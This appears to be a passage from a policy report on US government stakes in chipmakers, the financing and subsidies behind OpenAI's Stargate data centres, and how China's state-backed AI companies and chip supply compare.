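Shortly before the Intel deal, the government had taken its first equity stakes, including $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals. When it approved the sale of U.S. Steel to Nippon Steel of Japan, it also received a "golden share" with veto rights but no claim on U.S. Steel's profits. The number of stakes grew quickly after the Intel deal. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, counted 34 on 2 October, and DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, counted 40 three weeks later.

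According to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), the count includes some stakes that the government doesn't own yet, in the form of pending deals and unused warrants. It excludes investments by the Development Finance Corporation, an agency that Congress allowed in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Roytburg found no complete official list of stakes, and federal budget rules provide almost no way to record a rise in the value of shares.

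On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give nine of the companies $2.013 billion of CHIPS Act money for quantum computing. IBM would get $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million to build quantum chip factories. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti would get up to $100 million each, and Diraq up to $38 million. In return, each company would give the government a minority stake with no control.

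Some of these companies probably didn't need the money. In *Trump’s Presidential Portfolio Goes Quantum*, DeHaven (2026) notes that private investors put $1 billion into PsiQuantum and about $600 million into Quantinuum the year before. IBM had $14.7 billion of free cash flow in 2025. If IBM would have built its factory anyway, the government has only bought shares, which may be a good investment but adds little to the development of quantum computers.

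### Should taxpayers share the gains?

The administration's main argument is that a company that takes public money should share its success with the public. "We should get an equity stake for our money," Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC, as CBS News reported. The argument is close to Mazzucato's complaint about Tesla, and it has supporters in both parties. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders quickly backed the Intel stake, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

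The argument is reasonable for new deals, where a company can compare the offer with its alternatives. It works less well for Intel, which had already won the grants under different terms. Companies may also trust a government's promises less after it reopens its agreements.

Some critics on the left think the public got too little. An essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, criticizes Washington for buying common stock without the protections that preferred stock can carry, and for promising not to direct the company. These critics consider the government too passive an owner, while Cato's writers fear that it will interfere.

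Lincicome has evidence of interference. In 2025 the administration used its golden share to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. Trump and Lutnick also reportedly pressed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to have Intel make Apple's chips while Cook was asking for relief from tariffs. Nvidia and SpaceX have made deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. The White House didn't need any shares to press Apple, so the terms that make the government a passive shareholder in Intel offer little protection against such pressure. But the stake gives officials a reason to apply it, because every new customer for Intel raises the value of the government's investment.

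Intel warned investors that the government's interests might differ from theirs. The company makes 76% of its sales outside the United States, and foreign governments could treat it as state-backed.

Another objection is that nobody has decided when the government should sell. Klaassen (2026) contrasts the stakes with past bailouts in the Lawfare article *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, calling them "bids for control, without an exit strategy". "Control" describes U.S. Steel better than Intel, but the missing exit plan is a serious problem for both. When Congress created the $700 billion bank rescue fund in 2008, it appointed a special inspector general who reported every quarter. The new portfolio has no similar oversight. The Intel agreement lets the government sell only through large public offerings, but sets no date or target price.

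Waiting for a good moment to sell may not help. Lincicome expects private investors to leave if the government sells, so the sale itself could wipe out much of the profit. Selling over several years would reduce that risk but would also leave officials with an interest in Intel's share price for longer.

A Senate bill, S. 4798, would make the government sell its stakes and use the money to reduce the national debt. The Senate's defence bill would instead give the Pentagon explicit authority to take stakes (DeHaven, 2026, *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*). A change of president may not end the policy, since some Democrats want to make it permanent.

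### Did subsidised factories help the labs?

The CHIPS Act came too late to explain the labs' growth. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips from the factory, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Most of the other projects have taken longer, and none of these has supplied chips to a frontier lab. Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025, but has since postponed this to 2030 or 2031. Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and SK Hynix's in Indiana are due to open in 2028.

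Intel's existing factories have been more useful. A server full of AI chips also needs ordinary processors to manage it, and Phillips reports that Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in the latest quarter. But Intel was making server processors long before the CHIPS Act, and labs can also buy them from AMD, whose chips are made by TSMC. Without the Act, the labs would probably have had almost as much computing power up to 2025.

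Taiwan's government, rather than the US government, backed the factories that mattered most. Taiwan provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 and still owns about 6% of the company. That early investment is therefore more likely to have helped the American labs than the CHIPS Act is.

The Act could matter more from about 2027, when TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start making more advanced chips. It would be most valuable if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan. American factories still couldn't replace the lost supply, since TSMC has said only about 30% of its most advanced capacity will be in Arizona once it finishes the whole project.

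Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic received a CHIPS Act grant, so Washington can't suspend payments to them as it did to Intel. It can still affect them through their suppliers. The government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it could tax the chips that American labs import from Taiwan. It could also press Nvidia to move production to Intel, as it reportedly pressed Apple. If Intel's defect rate were higher than TSMC's, the labs would get fewer chips for their money.

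## Stargate and the data-centre boom

Private companies are paying for nearly all of the new AI data centres in the United States, including Stargate, a $500 billion programme that OpenAI and its partners launched at the White House. Federal and state governments have helped with tax relief, land and permits. That help is small compared with the total cost, but a state can delay even the best-funded project by withholding a permit.

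### From the White House to Texas

President Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Elon Musk, by then a rival of OpenAI, replied online that the investors didn't have the money.

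The partners have mostly made separate deals rather than building through one joint company. When OpenAI and Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in 2025, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that Stargate still existed only in name. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called Stargate the company's own "long-term effort".

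The building work is real, though. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and company filings to follow seven sites:

| Site | Planned power | Work began | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | On-site gas |
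| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Grid |

Together the Stargate sites would use about as much power as New York City at its peak. In April 2026 only the Abilene site was running. Epoch AI put its power at 0.3 GW, correcting a figure twice as high that it had published less than a week earlier. Work at Abilene had started more than six months before Stargate was announced at the White House, so the announcement can't have caused it.

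The running part of Abilene accounted for only a small share of the promised money. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects that the Milam site will cost $32.5 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 0.3 GW running at Abilene would cost about $8 billion, less than 2% of the promised $500 billion. Actual spending was higher because builders were also working on the other six sites. Milam had no computing power online by July, and the New Mexico site was still under construction in September.

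OpenAI announced in April that it had passed its 10 GW target three years early, but it was counting contracted capacity, most of it still unbuilt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had signed for 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, which was not one of Stargate's founding partners. OpenAI had also turned down an expansion at Abilene, paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

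In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) signed a 20-year lease for Stargate's largest site, with about 8 GW of computing, in Pike County, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. In *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, Nelson cites a New York Times report that this campus alone could cost as much as $500 billion. The first tenth of the campus should open in 2028.

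### Who is paying

OpenAI mainly rents the Stargate data centres. SoftBank or Oracle owns the computing equipment at each of the seven sites, while specialist developers build most of the buildings. These companies raise the money first and recover it from OpenAI over many years.

OpenAI's plans have grown well beyond the original $500 billion. In February 2026 it gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for computing, and in a July presentation the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives a lower figure of $750 billion by 2030.

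OpenAI's disclosed contracts are a better guide to what it has promised. The research firm Bernstein estimates that they would cost $614 billion by 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The largest are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and some of that falls due after 2030. OpenAI generally pays as each block of computing becomes available, so delays to a data centre also delay payment.

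The companies building the data centres carry much of the early risk. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. Oracle will have to repay its lenders even if OpenAI's sales disappoint.

### Finding the electricity

Stargate's developers have raised money more easily than they have secured grid connections. The wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. Several developers therefore decided to generate their own power.

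VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site power to the Shackelford County campus, now has permission to install 620 gas engines there with a total capacity of 2.6 GW, or about 4 MW each. Its first permit, for 210 engines, covered less than half of what the campus needed. On-site power saves time but usually costs more than grid power, and Cleanview found that Stargate's sites were still slower and more expensive to build than competitors' sites.

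The Pike County project is an attempt to build a data centre and its power supply together. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans 10 GW of new generation, nearly all from gas, and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the gas plant now going through permitting is much smaller, at about 2 GW.

### What an immediate write-off is worth

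Companies normally deduct the cost of computers from their taxable profit over six tax years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, lets them deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year.

Suppose a profitable company spends $1 billion on a data centre, of which $800 million goes on equipment that qualifies and $200 million on a building that doesn't. At the federal tax rate of 21%, deducting the equipment saves $168 million under either system. Only the timing differs:

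| Year | Tax saved, normal schedule | Tax saved, immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33.6 million | $168 million |
| 2 | $53.8 million | 0 |
| 3 | $32.3 million | 0 |
| 4 | $19.4 million | 0 |
| 5 | $19.4 million | 0 |
| 6 | $9.7 million | 0 |

The write-off gives the company an extra $134 million in the first year, which it pays back through higher taxes over the next five. This is in effect an interest-free loan from the Treasury. If the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the normal schedule is worth $147 million today, so the immediate write-off is worth about $21 million more, or 2% of the cost of the data centre.

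Even this slightly overstates the effect of the 2025 law. Under the old rules, companies could still have written off 20% of their equipment immediately in 2026, which reduces the gain from the new law to about $17 million. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion of AI investment in the United States this year. If all of it followed the example, the law would be worth about $10 billion to the companies, though some, including OpenAI, don't have enough profit to use the deduction. OpenAI may still benefit indirectly if its landlords charge lower rents.

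### Other public help

State tax exemptions can be worth more than the federal write-off. Texas waives its 6.25% sales tax on equipment for large data centres, which would save the company in the example $50 million, or about $40 million after federal tax. The company can save again whenever it replaces its chips, as long as the exemption lasts. About three dozen states offer similar exemptions. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 budget year, and Texas raised its estimate for 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion, according to Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against such subsidies.

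Some counties also give up property tax. Doña Ana County agreed to issue up to $165 billion of bonds for the New Mexico site, without lending or guaranteeing any of the money. The arrangement exempts the campus from property tax for 30 years. In return, the developers promised the county about $360 million, or 0.2% of the maximum value of the bonds.

The largest federal concession with a published estimate is an exemption for computer equipment from Trump's import taxes. It was worth about $19 billion in 2025, according to *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a brief from the research institute Data & Society. But those taxes were recent, so the exemption mostly spared companies a new cost.

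Federal land is harder to value. The Energy Department has offered four of its sites for data centres, and leases part of the Pike County site to an affiliate of SB Energy. The land itself is probably a minor saving. The power lines left over from the uranium plant are more valuable, because they can supply most of the first 800 megawatts. SB Energy has agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site.

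Faster permits could be worth far more than cheap land. Oracle's $300 billion contract covers about 4.5 GW. If it lasts between five and eight years, each gigawatt earns Oracle between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion a month, so even a short delay is expensive. Trump has ordered agencies to exempt more data centres from full environmental review. Pike County is in the FAST-41 programme, which puts federal reviews on a shared public timetable but doesn't waive any environmental law. Full federal reviews apply only where a federal agency has a significant role, so Trump's order does little for a data centre on private land with a state permit.

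The Energy Department also lends to power companies. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of AEP, the utility that serves Pike County. The next month it lent $1 billion to help restart a Three Mile Island reactor that will supply Microsoft. The subsidy is only the interest that borrowers save. A saving of one percentage point on $2.6 billion would be $26 million a year.

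Japan has also promised to invest $550 billion in American projects under a trade agreement with the United States, including $33.3 billion for the Pike County gas plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The two governments will share the income equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States will get 90%. Unlike the tax breaks, this arrangement could give the public a financial return.

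The government also helps American companies sell AI abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, less than a week after Trump agreed to give the Emirates access to advanced American chips. The project could not have gone ahead as planned without that decision. In July 2025 a presidential order offered loans, guarantees and insurance for exports of American AI systems, but Chen found few details about how much the government would spend.

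### How the public sums compare

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. They plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

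The import tax exemption, the write-off and the state sales-tax exemptions add up to roughly $30 billion a year, about 5% of the $600 billion of AI investment projected for the United States in 2026. This total combines figures from different years and leaves out permits and diplomacy, which have no clear price. The true total would have to be several times higher for public money to look like the main cause of the boom.

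The big technology companies were also expanding without presidential announcements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. Most of this construction would probably have gone ahead without federal help, though perhaps more slowly and with more of it overseas. Pike County is the main exception, because it depends on federal land and a trade agreement.

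### Did OpenAI want a federal guarantee?

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that banks, private equity and perhaps the government could help finance the company's chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow at a lower interest rate. Such a guarantee is valuable to the borrower even if the government never has to pay. If it cut the rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year, while taxpayers carried the risk of default.

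Critics accused OpenAI of asking for a bailout in advance. Friar wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her choice of word had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then ruled out any federal bailout, arguing that other labs would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

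Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House for other kinds of help. Its letter proposed extending the CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. At the current rate of 35%, the $800 million of equipment in the earlier example would earn a credit of $280 million, more than 13 times the gain from the immediate write-off. Altman's statement was consistent with the letter, because a tax credit doesn't make taxpayers responsible for OpenAI's debts, but the company was still asking for a very large amount of public money.

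In Ohio, OpenAI got its guarantee from Nvidia instead. If OpenAI stops paying rent or becomes insolvent, Nvidia will generally cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what SB Energy's side recovers by reletting or selling the property. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW and could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for any payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

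Nvidia has good reason to take the risk, since the campus will use only its chips. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the chips could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The deal suggests that OpenAI needed someone else's credit to build on this scale, as Friar had implied, but that the credit didn't have to come from the government.

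### Is the government taking on the industry's risk?

Brian Chen argues in "The Big AI State" that people who call Trump's AI policy deregulation miss how much the government is doing. It lowers the risk of building data centres, promotes American AI abroad and buys shares in suppliers such as Intel.

Chen accepts that the industry has plenty of private capital, but worries that data-centre loans could fail if AI companies earn less than investors expect. A data centre is valuable only while its tenants can pay, and the chips that secure many of its loans lose value quickly. Chen argues that tax relief, public loans and promises to buy power make returns more certain and keep investment going, so the public shares the risk "without a corresponding mechanism to share the rewards". He wants the government to keep these powers but use them for workers and communities. The AI Now Institute's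 Amba Kak similarly describes the government as almost committed to underwriting the market "no matter what".

The measures Chen lists differ in how much risk they move to the public. A loan guarantee makes taxpayers pay when a project fails, but faster permits don't. An immediate write-off is in between, because the Treasury bears 21% of the cost of the equipment through the deduction, then collects 21% of the profits. The economist E. Cary Brown noticed in 1948 that this makes the government a kind of silent partner, so the public can share in the rewards. Companies that borrow can usually deduct interest as well, which makes the arrangement less favourable to taxpayers.

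Chen's doubts about whether people would pay for AI also look weaker than they did in January 2026, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales have grown so quickly, but there is still reason for doubt. Chen cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that $5 trillion of global AI investment would need $650 billion of revenue a year to earn investors 10%. The two labs' combined sales are less than a fifth of that revenue. If the industry fell short, a government that had tied economic growth to data centres might find it hard to keep Sacks's promise.

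In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) also observe that private capital is plentiful, but they reach a different conclusion. Both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises Anthropic. In their view, businesses can fund AI because customers already want it, whereas nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate market. Companies do lack electricity, however. They cite an Anthropic estimate that American AI will need 50 GW of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses.

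Buchanan and Collins want the government to speed up grid connections, environmental reviews and interstate power lines, while companies pay for the construction. They also want more visas for researchers and more help against foreign spies. In return, the labs would help the government use AI for national security. This would bring the labs much closer to the government than they have been, and could make it harder for them to refuse its requests.

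The Stargate sites mostly support Buchanan and Collins's argument about power, since developers would be unlikely to install hundreds of gas engines if they could get a grid connection on time. Their argument about capital fits Amazon or Google better than OpenAI, which has relied on Oracle's borrowing and Nvidia's guarantee. Private money has been sufficient so far, but some of it depends on a few companies being willing to support their own customer.

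### Local opposition

Data centres used more than 4% of American electricity in 2024, and Chen cites a projection that their consumption will more than double by 2030. Residents worry about their bills, gas plants, water and noise. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) counted at least twelve states with proposals to pause construction. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the New Mexico site has faced protests and lawsuits (Darth Sahara, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*, 2026). Oracle responded by promising the state 2 GW of renewable energy, although the data centre will still run on gas.

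OpenAI has been trying to win over residents with money and promises. In Ohio it offered $40 million for local priorities. In November 2026, days after the midterm elections, it pledged to cover the full cost of power at future campuses (Combs 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the pledge applies to campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. As worded, it excludes most of Stargate, where OpenAI is a tenant, though SB Energy has separately agreed to pay for the new power lines in Ohio.

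The most serious interruption so far was in Texas, which stopped approving gas plants for data centres for about two months in the autumn of 2026. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause threatened to delay Chevron's decision on a power project for Microsoft until 2027. It probably had little effect on the nearly $90 billion of data centres already under construction in the state. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas began issuing permits again in November and approved about 5 GW within a week, including the 620 engines for Shackelford County.

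The federal government has less control over most of these sites than the states do. It can set conditions on the land it leases in Ohio and decide which chips may go to Abu Dhabi, but Texas decides whether OpenAI's suppliers may burn gas in Shackelford County. Three of the seven Stargate sites are in Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards. OpenAI could build future projects in another state, but it can't easily move a half-built campus.

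## How China's state-backed AI companies compare

China's government has invested in thousands of AI companies, while the US federal government owns no known shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But the US government restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Chinese labs therefore tend to have more state money than their American rivals but much less computing power, and their best models are months behind.

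### Government guidance funds

A government guidance fund invests in companies as a venture capital fund does, but it also has to serve public policy. A ministry, province or city sets it up, and a government agency usually manages it and can veto investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Many funds have to invest in their own region.

*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the rapid growth of these funds since 2014 to a reform of China's budget law. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces where the money went, using two commercial databases and China's company register to follow shareholdings through up to four layers. The tracing was difficult because the funds mostly invest in other funds, and 73% of the money passed through at least one other fund.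 The study covered 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital, and linked more than 90% of the money to companies that sell goods or services.

The researchers searched the register for AI companies, using terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation" in business descriptions, and found 1.4 million. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised or were promised nearly twice that $184 billion in 2026 alone.

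Even the $184 billion probably overstates how much went to AI. Frierson's *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority* reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised $82 billion of venture capital from all sources between 2013 and 2022, compared with $213 billion in the United States. The difference in dates is unlikely to explain why Chinese government funds alone appear to have invested more than twice that $82 billion. Beraja and colleagues must be using a much wider definition of an AI company, and few of their 9,623 companies are likely to be training large models.

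### What the 71% figure means

Of the 9,623 government-backed AI companies, 4,115 also received private venture capital and 5,508 did not. The government invested before private investors in about 71% of the 4,115, which is only about 30% of all the government-backed companies.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a government stake as a sign of official approval, which matters because a Chinese company's prospects can depend heavily on official policy. They were much more likely to invest after a government fund had chosen the company directly than after government money came through another fund. The pattern was stronger among companies that had produced little software, where investors had less other evidence to judge.

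This fits the signal theory but doesn't prove that government money attracted private money. A fund that chooses a company directly may know more about it, and private investors might have found the same company later anyway. Some government funds also have instructions to invest early, which would put them first even if nobody followed their lead. The researchers had no random assignment to separate these explanations, and they acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism or tell whether the results justify the cost.

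Their growth figures also need careful reading. Government-backed companies increased their software output by around 500% after the investment, a faster rate than that of privately backed companies. But the privately backed companies started with about three times as much software and still finished with more. For example, a company that goes from two programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many programs.

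SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* describes a 2019 experiment in which Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked fund managers to rate invented profiles of possible investors, whose government ties were varied at random. Private managers disliked state investors on average, and the most successful managers disliked them most, mainly because they feared political interference. The experiment was about investment in funds rather than AI companies, but it suggests that the best companies may avoid state money too.

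Guidance funds probably matter most in poorer provinces, some of which have almost no private venture capital. The leading AI labs are in rich cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou, where private investors are easier to find. Local politics can also distort how the funds invest. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* points to weak supervision and to local leaders who use the funds to advance their careers.

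### Zhipu and DeepSeek

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is an example of a lab with state investors. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019. The technology companies Alibaba and Tencent invested, and in March 2025 funds from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of about $250 million. OpenAI, a competitor, has put Zhipu's total state-backed investment at more than $1.4 billion. Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

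DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades shares using mathematical models. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China, and set up DeepSeek in 2023. The company had taken no outside venture capital when its R1 model became famous in January 2025. China's best-known AI breakthrough therefore owed little to government guidance funds, though public universities had trained many of the people who built it.

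The state has more formal power over Zhipu because it owns shares. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese government investments often come with decision-making rights, although minority shareholders usually can't run a company on their own. The two labs are otherwise in the same position. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to submit them for official security review. A 2017 law also requires every Chinese organisation to assist the intelligence services.

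Informal government pressure may matter more than state shareholdings. Liang met China's premier in January 2025 and President Xi Jinping the following month. According to later press reports, DeepSeek restricted some employees' foreign travel, and officials encouraged it to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes the model's delay to its use of Huawei chips. If these reports are right, a lab with no state shareholder lost time because it followed the government's industrial strategy.

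DeepSeek's relationship with Huawei has since become more useful. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's newer chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* still treats it as an open question whether a frontier model can be trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

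State ties can also hurt a company abroad. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which stops companies from selling it American technology without a licence.

### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The chip rule covered products that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and that scored 4,800 or more on this measure:

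score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, which was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

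A year later the department dropped the connection test, so the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H200, a leading chip of the same generation, scored 15,832. But the H20's memory was almost as fast as the H200's, and memory speed often limits performance when a chatbot is answering users. The H20 was therefore much better for running models than one would expect from its score.

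| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100, the H100 and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

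Nvidia's lobbying helped loosen the export rules. City Journal reports that the government reversed its position on the H20 after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, appealed directly to Trump. Huang also lobbied for months to sell the H200. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls later pressed staff to approve sales faster.

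By then, China's government was limiting imports of Nvidia's chips. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

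Under earlier rules, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, a gap the November rule addresses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. They also need one for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the data-centre requirement starts after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

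### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this estimate for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units, which indicate how much power the computers use. Moving fans helped to show which buildings were running. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside.

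The central estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the Colossus estimate is right. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

The national gap in computing capacity is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times.

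Export controls are a major reason China can't close the gap quickly. It has plenty of electricity, but it can't buy the best chipmaking machines or freely import high-bandwidth memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach about 11%.

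Chinese labs are also limited by money. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without export controls, Chinese labs would have more chips, but probably still fewer than American labs.

### How far behind the models are

The best US models are about six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to Freedom Frequency. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. Public rankings can make the gap look smaller because they leave out unreleased models. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on a leading index when it was released in July 2026, behind two American models.

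Computing power alone would suggest a longer lag. Korinek and Vipra cited a growth rate of 3.1 times a year for the computing power behind the leading models. At that rate, a country with one-seventh to one-ninth as much computing power as the leader would be nearly two years behind. This is only a rough guide, because a lab can concentrate its chips on one model, but Chinese labs seem to have made up about a year by other means.

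Some of this came from efficient engineering. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run would cost only $5.6 million at normal rental prices, excluding research and earlier experiments. Some may have come from banned chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. That is a strong claim from a small outlet, and some of the training may have taken place legally outside China.

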